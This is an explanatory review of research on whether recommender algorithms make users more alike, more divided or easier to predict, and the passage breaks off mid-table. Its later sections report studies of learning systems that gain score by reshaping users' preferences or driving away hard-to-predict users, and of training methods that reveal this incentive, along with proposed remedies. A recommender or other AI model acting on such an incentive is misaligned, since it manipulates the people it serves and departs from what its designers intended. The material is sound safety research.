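# Do recommendation algorithms make their users more alike, more divided or easier to predict?

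## What it means for a recommender to change its users

A recommender is a computer system that selects and orders items for each user of a service. Recommenders arrange posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, line up videos on YouTube and TikTok, and suggest products on Amazon, songs on Spotify and films on Netflix. Most predict how likely a user is to click on, watch, like, reply to or buy each item they could show, and put the items with the highest estimates near the top. These actions, as recorded by the service, are usually called engagement. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Social media companies made recommenders central to their products only in the 2010s.

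People respond to what a recommender shows them, and the recommender then learns from their responses, so it may change the behaviour it predicts. It might make its users more alike by drawing them towards the same popular items, or it might push them apart, for instance in politics. It might also make each user easier to predict, with or without either of the other changes.

Worries about personalized media are older than most of these systems. In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted a "Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader would design personally. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his book *Republic.com* (2001) that such filtering would fracture public debate and feed extremism. By 2007, in the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, he thought this was happening to many people. Sunstein was writing largely about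 readers who do the filtering themselves. Eli Pariser's 2011 term "filter bubble" described filtering by the service, which he thought would limit people's exposure to anything that departs from their existing preferences. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) point out in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* that Pariser gave no definition that researchers could measure. People who disagree about whether filter bubbles exist are partly disagreeing about what would count as one.

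In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system that maximizes clicks does better by changing what people like than by finding out what they like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage and agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way. It argues that existing systems probably don't, because people are hard to change and any gain from changing them would be small compared with the gain from showing them what they already want.

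### The recommender cycle

A large service has too many items to score them all, so a fast first step narrows them to a few hundred. A model then predicts engagement with each one. The documentation for X's "For You" feed (X, 2026) lists fifteen predictions for every post, including the probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, block its author or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts from one author, it sorts the posts by score.

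Suppose a recommender counts a like as 1, a reply as 10 and a block as −50 (these weights are invented). A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more contentious post, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2% for the same three actions, scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. The recommender ranks the contentious post first, although fewer people would like it and twice as many would block its author.

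The service then records what the user does, even if they only scroll past. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos, according to an estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

Retraining lets a recommender learn from behaviour it may have influenced, sometimes within minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The system uses a key unique to each request to match users' actions, such as clicks and likes, with the features the model used to make its recommendation. It trains on these labelled examples as they arrive, and every few minutes or so it sends the changed parameters to the machines that serve live users. The paper's stated reason for updating so often is that people's interests shift, sometimes from one minute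 to the next, and an out-of-date model predicts them badly. But some of those shifts may be responses to the model's own recent output, and the data don't identify which ones.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this feedback loop in general terms as one in which users' choices determine the data that train the recommender, and the recommender's output influences their later choices. These data record how users responded to what the system showed them, but contain very little about what the same users would have done if it had shown them something else.

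### Two ways to lower the error

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system's outputs cause in its own input data.

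Such a shift can change the makeup of a site's audience without changing any individual user. Suppose half of the users are fickle and click on a given kind of story with probability 0.5, while the other half are devoted to it and click with probability 0.95. If the site shows so many of these stories that the fickle users leave, the remaining audience is easier to predict. A shift can also change individuals, when exposure alters their interest in a kind of content. Krueger and colleagues say that neither is bad in itself. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the data it receives. They object when designers wanted a better predictor of existing users and got a different set of users. They use simulations to test which training methods lead a system to exploit that possibility.

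"Easier to predict" has an exact meaning here. A common measure of error for yes-or-no events is log loss. If a system gives a click the probability *q*, its loss is −ln *q* when the user clicks and −ln(1 − *q*) when the user does not. A forecast of 0.95 costs 0.05 if the click comes and 3.00 if it fails to come. When the user's true probability of clicking is *p*, the average loss over many occasions is

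−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Even then it does not reach zero, unless the user is certain to click or certain not to. What remains is the entropy of the user's behaviour:

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Total loss is therefore this remainder plus a penalty for the gap between *q* and *p*. Better forecasting shrinks the penalty, but the remainder shrinks only if the users change.

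Now give a system perfect knowledge of every user's probability, so that the penalty is zero, and compare four populations.

| Population | Are users alike? | Average click rate | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone clicks with probability 0.5 | Yes | 50% | 0.693 |
| Half click with probability 0.05, half with 0.95 | No | 50% | 0.199 |
| Everyone clicks with probability 0.95 | Yes | 95% | 0.199 |
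| Everyone clicks with probability 0.05 | Yes | 5% | 0.199 |

The users in the top row are identical but as hard to predict as a coin flip. A recommender could cut its loss by 71% either by splitting them into two opposed camps or by turning them all into eager clickers. Polarization and homogenization can therefore each make users easier to predict.

The divided population is easy to predict only if the system can tell which camp each user belongs to. A system that cannot do this can do no better than forecast 0.5 for everybody, which gives a loss of 0.693, the same as for the coin-flippers. Once it learns who belongs to which camp, its loss drops to 0.199, even though no user has changed. Prediction error could therefore fall over time either because the recommender is changing its users or because it is learning what they are already like.

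Low error and high engagement are also different aims. The bottom row is as predictable as the one above it, but nearly worthless to a company that makes its money from clicks. It is also the closest of the four to real life. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. If the true rate is 1%, a program that forecast 1% for every post and every user would have a log loss of only 0.056 without using any information about individual users. Predicting which post in a hundred will get the click is hard, because people, Narayanan writes, are "just not that predictable". ByteDance's engineers therefore judged *Monolith* mainly by a ranking measure, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Russell's claim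 concerns a system that maximizes clicks, and predictability is useful to such a system only if it leads to more clicks.

The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes methods that use the entropy of users' records to estimate an upper limit on how well any algorithm could predict those users. But if a recommender helped to produce the records, researchers cannot tell from the limit alone whether the recommender changed it.

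A change that makes users easier to predict does not show that the recommender selected items to cause it. Users can become more alike because a recommender has more data on popular items and keeps showing them, or more divided because of an election. Krueger and colleagues note that a system may also change its users by accident, even if its training does not reward it for their future predictability. Showing that a recommender works towards predictability would require evidence that it picks items because of their later effect on users, and data on users' behaviour alone rarely provide that.

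### What users see, choose, prefer and believe

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that changing what people are shown can affect their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. Each of these needs its own kind of measurement, but people often treat a study of one as a study of another.

Changes in what users see are the easiest to establish, since a new ranking rule alters it directly. What users choose depends on both what they see and what they want. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, a person's probability of picking an item depends on the list on offer and the person's current preferences, and only the list and the pick are observable. A listener who likes jazz and folk equally will play only jazz if her service offers nothing else, and her history will look like that of a jazz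 devotee. Her preferences have changed only if she still favours jazz when folk is offered again.

A recommender can also make someone easier to predict by giving them information, without necessarily changing their preferences. In the Effective Altruism Forum post's example, a recommender introduces someone to an unfamiliar YouTube channel. That person will now predictably click on the channel's later videos, so the system gains accuracy and clicks, but the person may want the same things as before and have found a new source of them. Much of the evidence people bring to Russell's claim about preferences is about choices instead.

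Beliefs are also distinct from preferences. Someone can come to believe a false story without liking such stories any better, or develop a taste for angry political videos without changing any opinions. But the two interact. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which exposure to a fake news story made it seem more accurate, which would presumably raise later interest in similar content. According to Carroll and colleagues, as of 2022 nobody had measured how much real services influence preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways.

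### Alike, varied and divided

Homogenization means that a recommender makes users' choices more alike than they would have been without it. The comparison matters because people have narrow and overlapping tastes anyway. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) reports earlier findings that people who choose without recommendations also behave as if they were in filter bubbles, and that recommenders can widen what users consume.

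A direct way to measure how alike two users are is to divide the number of items that appear in both their histories by the number of distinct items in the two histories combined. Two people with ten items each, two in common, score 2/18, or 0.11. If they come to share five, the score rises to 5/15, or 0.33. Barlacchi and colleagues average this score over all pairs of users.

Individual diversity is the variety of items one user consumes, while aggregate diversity is how widely all users' consumption spreads over the catalogue. One can rise while the other falls. For example, suppose a hundred readers each buy three obscure books that none of the others buy, and their bookshop then persuades them all to buy the same two bestsellers as well. Each reader now has a more varied shelf, but the shop's sales are more concentrated and its customers are more alike.

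Findings about diversity also depend on how it is measured. Barlacchi and colleagues measure individual diversity by applying the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to how often a user consumed each item in their history. This captures how evenly people spread their attention over things they already consume, so a person can score as more diverse without trying anything new. This happened in one of their simulations of music listening, where listeners' plays became more even while the music gained almost no new listeners.

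Anwar and colleagues measure variety by content. They place every item on a line of genres, then measure how far apart users' average positions are and how widely each user's choices range. Their index of the filter-bubble effect is the variance between users' averages divided by the typical variance within a user. If one viewer watches films at positions 1, 2 and 3 and another at 7, 8 and 9, the index is 13.5. It falls to zero if both switch to 4, 5 and 6, or if both switch to 1, 5 and 9. In the first case, the index falls because the viewers have become the same, though each still watches as narrow a range as before.

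The term "polarization" is used even more loosely. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) counts at least twelve definitions in the literature. Two are enough to cover most of the evidence on recommenders. Ideological polarization means that people's political positions move further apart. Affective polarization is the gap between the warmth people feel for their own political side and the warmth they feel for the other. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 60. The gap can widen even when people's views on taxes or immigration don't change.

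Homogenization concerns what people consume, so a recommender can homogenize its users and still divide them. For example, supporters of two parties can watch the same viral clip and like each other less afterwards.

### What each kind of study can establish

An audit examines a platform from outside, using test accounts or data that users supply. Researchers can set up accounts that differ only in what they have watched, then compare the recommendations each one gets. This gives good evidence about what the system offers to an account with a particular history. But a scripted account has no preferences or beliefs to change, and it may click in ways that few people would.

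Observational records, such as browsing histories or platform logs, can cover millions of real people. They can show how much extreme or varied content users consume and whether they reached it through a recommendation, a search or a link from elsewhere. Causes are harder to establish from these records. If someone watches partisan videos and is recommended more of them, the recommender may be influencing the viewer or responding to the viewer's tastes, and the feedback loop ensures that both happen to some degree.

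Randomized experiments deal with that problem by assigning feeds by chance. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. Researchers can also survey the participants to test for changes in belief and feeling as well as in clicks. Pappalardo and colleagues, who reviewed 144 articles, found few such studies of social media, because running them requires access to a platform's users and its recommender. They also note that people in the control group see, talk to and imitate people in the treatment group, so an experiment of any size can misjudge what would happen if the whole population switched feeds. Most experiments are also short, and a feedback loop that works over years may have little measurable effect in a few weeks.

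Simulations have no such limits on time or access. A researcher can run artificial users through two years of monthly retraining, repeat the run with the recommender switched off, and read every preference directly. Simulation is therefore the best tool for finding out whether a mechanism could produce an effect and under what conditions, but it does not establish that the effect occurs on any actual service. Findings can also conflict between studies that use simulation. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a simulation tool, lists simulations of echo chambers among the work with conflicting findings. The results depend on how the modeller has written the users. If their tastes are fixed, their choices can still converge, but the simulation cannot show a recommender changing what they want.

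## Simulated users with fixed tastes: the 2018 homogenization study

Services retrain their recommenders on data that earlier recommendations helped to produce. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this "algorithmic confounding" in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, and they used a simulation to study its effect on people's choices. They presented the paper at a recommender systems conference in October 2018, and later researchers have rebuilt their simulation or borrowed its measures. The simulated users' tastes never change, so if the users become more alike, the cause is what the recommender shows them.

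### How the simulated users choose

Each user gets a certain value, or utility, from each item. Chaney and colleagues split it into two parts:

*V* = *P* + *Q*

*P* is the part the user can judge beforehand, for instance from a film's description, and *Q* is the part the user discovers only by consuming the item. The recommender has access to neither, so it has to estimate what people like from what they pick.

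The total, *V*, depends on how closely a list of 20 numbers for the user's tastes matches a list of 20 for the item's attributes. The simulation draws both lists at random, with some tastes much more common than others, and then keeps them fixed. On average, *P* makes up 98% of *V*, so these users can judge very accurately what they will enjoy.

At every step, each user picks the item with the highest value of *f*(*n*) × *P*, where *n* is the item's position in the recommender's list and *f*(*n*) = *n*^−0.8. The multiplier is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second, 0.28 for the fifth and 0.16 for the tenth. Suppose the top film has a *P* of 0.2 and another film has a *P* of 0.9. In tenth place, the better film scores only 0.14, so the user takes the worse one despite being able to tell which is better. In fifth place, the better film scores 0.25 and the user picks it. Since users already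 know nearly everything about an item's value, the recommender influences them almost entirely through position.

Simulated users never pick the same item twice. At each step, the simulation adds ten new items and mixes them at random into every user's list, to represent items people find without the recommender's help.

Chaney and colleagues put 100 such users through six recommenders:

- Popularity gives everyone the same list, with the most consumed items first.
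- Content filtering matches an item's tags with those of the user's earlier picks.
- Social filtering favours what the user's connections have picked.
- Matrix factorization compresses the record of who picked what into a few hidden features for each user and item, and predicts from how well they match.
- Random puts items in random order.
- Ideal ranks items by the user's true *V*, which no real service could know.

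The study ran every simulation with ten random seeds and averaged the results. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 time intervals, but both of its training schedules add up to 100. In one, the recommender gathers data for 50 steps, trains once and runs for 50 more. In the other, it gathers data for ten steps and retrains at each of the remaining 90. *T-RECS*, which rebuilt the study from its published description, used 100 steps. Ten new items per step make 1,000 items by the end, which is probably where the larger number came from.

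### Why the baseline is an ideal recommender

Chaney and colleagues use the Jaccard index to measure how alike two users are. It is the number of items that appear in both users' histories divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two users with ten items each score 4/16, or 0.25, if they share four items, and 5/15, or 0.33, if they share five.

A rise like that isn't necessarily bad, since two people who love westerns should end up watching many of the same ones. Chaney and colleagues therefore also run the same users through the ideal recommender and subtract the overlap it produces. If a pair would share four items under ideal recommendations and shares five under matrix factorization, the excess is 0.08. If the baseline were random recommendations instead, every shared western would count as homogenization, even those both viewers were glad to find.

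They pair each user with whoever the recommender currently represents as most similar, to test whether like-minded users are becoming more alike. They also pair users at random, to test whether the whole population is converging.

### What retraining did

After a single round of training, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. This was probably because users had already picked the highest-ranked items and could not pick them again, while new items kept arriving.

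Retraining at every step had a much larger effect. Overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and it kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Randomly matched users also became more alike. Popularity had the largest effect on them, matrix factorization and social filtering had similar effects, and content filtering had the smallest, though still above the ideal level. This happens because an item that gets some early picks moves up the lists, where it gets more picks, and the next round of training treats those picks as evidence of taste.

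The paper bases its claim of decreased utility on comparisons between individual users. Under all the algorithms, users who got less utility relative to ideal recommendations generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes lose out because the recommender's simplified model of users doesn't capture those tastes. That is plausible, but the finding is a correlation. If a recommender models someone's tastes poorly, it may give them unsuitable items that other people also get. The poor model would then reduce their utility, and the similarity would be a side effect.

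Chaney and colleagues also measured how unequally consumption was spread over the items, using the Gini coefficient. If there are *n* items, ordered from least to most popular, and *x*ᵣ is the number of users who consumed the item in place *r*, then

G = Σ (2*r* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵣ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵣ).

If four films have five viewers each, the Gini coefficient is 0. If the same 20 viewings are split 1, 2, 3 and 14, it is 0.5. It approaches 1 when a single film in a large catalogue gets all the viewings.

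The feedback loop amplified each recommender's effect on this inequality, but inequality did not depend only on how much users' choices overlapped. Matrix factorization homogenized users about as much as content filtering did, yet it concentrated consumption more. For example, if 100 users were split into ten groups of ten and each group watched its own set of films, members of a group would be identical to each other, but every film would be equally popular. If all 100 users watched one group's films instead, each user would match their nearest neighbour just as closely, but consumption would be far more unequal.

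The simulated users converge in their behaviour, but their preferences don't change. Chaney and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed, and they remark that recommenders may not alter underlying preferences anyway, especially over short periods. If they had switched everyone to ideal recommendations after step 100, the users would still have chosen by the tastes they had at step 1. Because fixed tastes are an assumption of the study, it is not evidence that real recommenders leave preferences untouched.

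Chaney and colleagues describe a problem with how recommenders are tested, though their study doesn't track prediction error. Companies and researchers often test a recommender on records from people who were already using one, which favours systems similar to the old one. After long exposure to matrix factorization, users would tend to appear more predictable when tested with another matrix factorization system, even if their tastes hadn't changed. A preliminary experiment suggested a partial remedy, since weighting the training data to correct for this bias raised utility and reduced homogenization.

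### A replication that turned on one line of code

The *T-RECS* researchers reran the study without asking for the original code, using 400 trials of each recommender instead of ten. They found the same broad pattern. Repeated training led to far more homogenization, and random recommendations stayed close to the ideal baseline.

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Simulation as Experiment*, a paper from the same group, that the replication took months. At first they matched each user with the person whose *true* tastes were most similar, whereas the original study used the recommender's own estimate of similarity. The two versions differ by a single line of code. With the true matches, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more alike than the random one did.

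This reversal probably occurs because a recommender gives similar lists to users it represents as similar, so the original method tends to select the pairs that the recommender is making more alike. Matching users by their true tastes tests whether like-minded people find the same things, which an ideal recommender achieves better than one that must estimate those tastes. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable and argue that the field needs to agree on common measures.

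The reversal does not affect the comparison of randomly matched users, because that comparison does not depend on estimating which users are similar. If both findings hold, imperfect recommenders make randomly matched users more alike than their tastes warrant and like-minded users less alike than they could be. A system with only a rough estimate of each user's tastes would produce both effects.

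The items users converge on may also be partly accidental. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022) simulates users who choose according to an underlying model while a recommender trains on their choices. The recommender's errors made an item's popularity vary widely from one run to the next. Someone who saw only one run might infer that users shared a taste for its clear favourites, though another run with the same rules would have produced different ones.

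Chaney and colleagues also draw new items from a fixed distribution, so users' choices don't affect what gets made. *T-RECS* replaced this with creators who adjust their output towards whatever users have just picked. Each creator's range narrowed over time, even under random recommendations, and it narrowed most under popularity and social filtering. The narrowing results from the assumption that creators follow their recent successes, and the choice of recommender affects how far it goes.

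### Users who learn and users whose interests move

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* assumes that users have fixed tastes but are uncertain about them. Its 200 items are arranged in a circle, with similar items next to each other, and each user consumes 20. Trying one item changes what the user expects from its neighbours. In a small example with four items, a user expects 0 from each, tries one and gets 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from the items on either side and 0.125 from the one opposite, so she chooses a neighbour next. If she gets −0.5 from the first item instead, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the opposite item. She then tries the opposite item, unless she dislikes uncertainty enough to prefer items similar to the one she knows. Users can therefore narrow their consumption without a recommender.

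The recommender in this model shows users how much people in general value each item. Each user's consumption becomes more varied than it would have been without recommendations, because users are drawn to distant parts of the catalogue, but they are all drawn to the same parts. Average overlap between users is lowest without recommendations, higher when users know their own tastes perfectly, and highest with recommendations. As in Chaney and colleagues' study, recommendations push overlap above the ideal level.

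The simulated recommender is never retrained, however. It has the general value of every item from the start, so a shared source of information is enough to make users more alike, even without a feedback loop. The narrowing of each user's consumption depends on the assumption that similar items have similar values, and it disappears when the simulation sets that correlation to zero. More varied consumption also doesn't reliably mean that users are better off in this model. Among users who don't mind uncertainty and get no recommendations, those with more varied histories tend to do worse, because they often moved on after a disappointment.

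In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption of fixed tastes. They model one user whose interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she passes it over. If her interest is *μ*, she clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−*μ*), which is 50% when *μ* is 0, 95% when it is 3 and 5% when it is −3. Her clicks therefore become easier to predict as *μ* moves away from 0 in either direction.

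Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item will eventually pass any limit if the system never stops showing it to her. This happens even when the recommender picks items at random, though slowly. In their simulation, each recommender chose from 100 items and showed the user five at a time for 5,000 steps. Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests both soon narrowed to about five.

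A recommender that always chose the items with the strongest reinforcement changed the simulated user's interests fastest and collected the most clicks in the long run. The researchers gave it the reinforcement rates, so the result doesn't show that a learning system would find this policy. Simulations of deliberate preference change address that question. Recommending unfamiliar items slowed the change in interests, and a steady supply of new items could stop it, because the recommender then didn't have to keep showing any item indefinitely.

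These results all depend on the rule that clicking strengthens interest. In a simple linear version where strong interest tends to weaken again, as it might when someone tires of a song, interest settles at a stable level. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly, and they do not estimate the rule from real users.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, apply a similar rule to whole populations and conclude that homogenization is inevitable. Their users tend to approve of items that fit their existing interests, and each response moves those interests further. In the simplest version of their equations, every round multiplies a user's interest in a category by one plus a constant times the category's share of the catalogue. With a constant of 0.1 and a catalogue that is 60% comedies and 40% dramas, interest in comedy grows by 6%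 a round and interest in drama by 4%. After 100 rounds, someone who began with equal interest in both is nearly seven times as interested in comedy as in drama. Users who start out liking comedy converge on it because the catalogue contains more of it.

"Inevitable" is too strong. A user who starts out disliking comedy moves the other way, and the proof covers only pairs of users who already lean strongly in the same direction on some category. This version of the equations also leaves out the degree of personalization, so we can learn little from the proof about recommenders themselves.

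Their simulations bear more directly on predictability. On data from the review site Ciao, the share of recommendations that matched users' interests rose over time at every level of personalization they tried. The simulated recommender has direct access to users' current interests, so the improvement came from changes in the users, not from learning more about them. Users became easier to predict, as Russell describes, even though the recommender was not optimizing for this. The result follows from a rule about human psychology that the researchers built into the simulation.

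### Real catalogues and simulated opinions

Several recent simulations start from real records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses Amazon purchases. It found that the feedback loop made each shopper's purchases more diverse but concentrated overall demand on a few popular products. It also found that some recommenders made shoppers' purchase histories increasingly similar.

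Barlacchi and colleagues qualify the first of these findings in their 2026 study of retail and music. Individual consumption can become more diverse as users accept recommendations more often. But when the researchers held the acceptance rate constant and followed users over time, individual diversity fell under every recommender. They call the apparent gain illusory. Both results can be correct, because the first compares users with each other and the second compares them with their own past. People who rely heavily on recommendations may have more varied histories than people who rarely do, even while everyone's variety declines.

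*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) removes taste from users' choices altogether, rather than keeping it fixed. Its simulated users pick at random from a list of 30 recommendations and nearly always rate the item highly. Across four datasets of films, music and consumer products, some algorithms still recommended a less diverse range of items and favoured popular ones more as they retrained. Users' preferences when choosing cannot explain this change, so it must come from the algorithms and the records they started with. The simulated users are also as compliant as possible, because they never look beyond the list. Reordering the lists to give less popular items more room had lasting benefits when the researchers chose the right settings.

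Simulations of opinions more often end in division. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) models 500 social media users with opinions between −1 and 1. Each user moves towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own view and ignores the rest. Users sometimes also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow a more agreeable stranger suggested by the recommender. When the recommender chose posts by similarity of opinion, users sorted themselves into like-minded networks before their opinions split. The split came later but was deeper. When recommendations were based on shared connections, opinions tended to split first. The results depend heavily on the cut-off, which makes a user at 0 move towards a post at 0.4 but ignore one at 0.5.

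*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) replaces such rules with language models. In the main experiments, 100 simulated users discuss remote work for 200 steps. A language model writes each post and decides how every reader's stance changes. The researchers measure polarization as the variance of opinions, which can be at most 1 on their scale. It averaged 0.64 at the end of runs without recommendations, and recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. Part of the increase occurred because users saw more posts with recommendations. When the researchers compared runs after equal numbers of exposures, the difference shrank to 0.04 to 0.08.

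Their simulation has no cut-off for disagreement, but the language models introduce their own biases. After reading a post from the opposing side, the simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek's model tended to shift opinions slightly in the negative direction and GPT-4.1-mini in the positive direction, whatever the post. The users also have no memory of earlier posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues consider it an open question how closely such simulations reflect human behaviour. This matters because a tendency to harden against opposing views could by itself produce much of the polarization.

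## Simulated users whose tastes can be changed

A recommender might be able to raise its score by changing its users but never learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims about incentives. An incentive is *present* when a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* when training would lead the system to adopt the behaviour more often than chance would, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* when the system behaves that way.

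If some of a news site's readers are harder to predict than others, a recommender could score better by driving them away. This incentive stays hidden when training scores the recommender only on the current reader's click, because the score ignores how today's article affects tomorrow's audience. A training method that compares recommenders after weeks of use could reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender might not learn to drive these readers away, because learning which articles drive away which readers may be too hard, or because better forecasting would improve its score more.

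Russell's argument about clicks implies that recommendation systems have an incentive to change their users. Whether that incentive affects a system's behavior depends on how engineers train the system, and several groups of researchers have studied this in simulations.

### A test with two numbers

Krueger and colleagues designed tests so simple that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so 0 is the best prediction for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the program's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

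Predicting 0 for the second number gives an expected squared error of 1. Predicting *c* gives 1 + *c*², so a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error. It also makes the first number easier to predict, reducing that number's expected error from σ² to 0 at the next step. Total error therefore falls whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. If σ² is 1, a program that always predicts 0 has a total error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has a total of about 1.25.

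Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a program after each step in the direction that would have reduced that step's error. It ignores the effect on the next step's error, so it always pulls the second prediction towards 0. As Krueger and colleagues expected, programs that learned this way almost never accepted a larger error at one step to reduce the error at the next.

Switching to population-based training, without changing the score, often led programs to exploit the effect of their predictions on the next number. This method trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Developers use it to tune settings such as the learning rate. Here it ranked programs by their error on the last step before each comparison. A program that had predicted above 0.5 one step earlier had an easier number to forecast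 on that last step, so it was more likely to be copied. Exploitation was more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual program, and when comparisons were more frequent.

Their other test suggests that it is hard to guarantee that training will produce a shortsighted agent. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. An agent that values only the current round should defect, and agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method did. Under population-based training, which compares agents and copies the more successful ones, many learned to cooperate, even when the comparisons took place every round and left no time for a long-term gain to appear. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round,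 so it tends to receive the reward for that earlier move, and the comparison credits that reward to its current policy.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, can make a similar error without a population. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, although the researchers had to choose unusual starting conditions to get this result.

### A news site and a remedy that failed

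Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each program to a different copy at every step. If a program makes the next step easier, a competing program gets the benefit. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level found without population-based training.

They then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something according to their interests. That type of reader becomes more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interested them. Their interest in the top article's subject also rises, whether or not they clicked on it. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

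With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of reader.

Some of this would happen with any accurate recommender, since showing readers what they like keeps them coming back. Krueger and colleagues so also compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as reader types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

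Context swapping did not work on the news site. It made ordinary recommenders learn less well, and under population-based training it had no notable effect on how much readers changed. The copies began with identical readers, but the programs changed the readers differently in each copy, so the best recommendations in one could be wrong in another. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) also points out that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because each program eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced.

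Their alternative scores each recommendation as though the reader's interests were developing under some default policy, so the score excludes any gain that comes from changing those interests. They illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. Under the new objective, the agent takes the long path, because the calculation treats the person as still standing there. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

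On the simulated news site, this method removed the recommender's incentive to change readers' interests. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this does not make a recommender safe, since it can still change people as a side effect of optimizing for something else.

### A circle of tastes

Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated users a more detailed psychology. Tastes and items are points on a circle. The engagement value of an item is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 on the opposite side. Users' tastes start near 130°. Users tend to move towards tastes that will be easier to satisfy, and they expect future recommendations to resemble the current ones. Someone who keeps getting items near 270° will therefore tend to develop a taste for them.

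The researchers also made choices less random in some regions of the circle. The parameter that controls this peaks at 1 around 80° and at 4 around 270°. Suppose half of a list matches a user's taste exactly and the other half lies at a right angle to it. The user picks a matching item 73% of the time at 80° and 98% of the time at 270°, so expected engagement is 0.73 and 0.98 respectively. The simulation therefore builds in Russell's mechanism, since users with certain tastes are more predictable and their predictability produces engagement.

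Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They rewarded some recommenders only for immediate engagement (myopic training) and others for engagement at later steps as well (long-horizon training). They then scored the items users picked against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.

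| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
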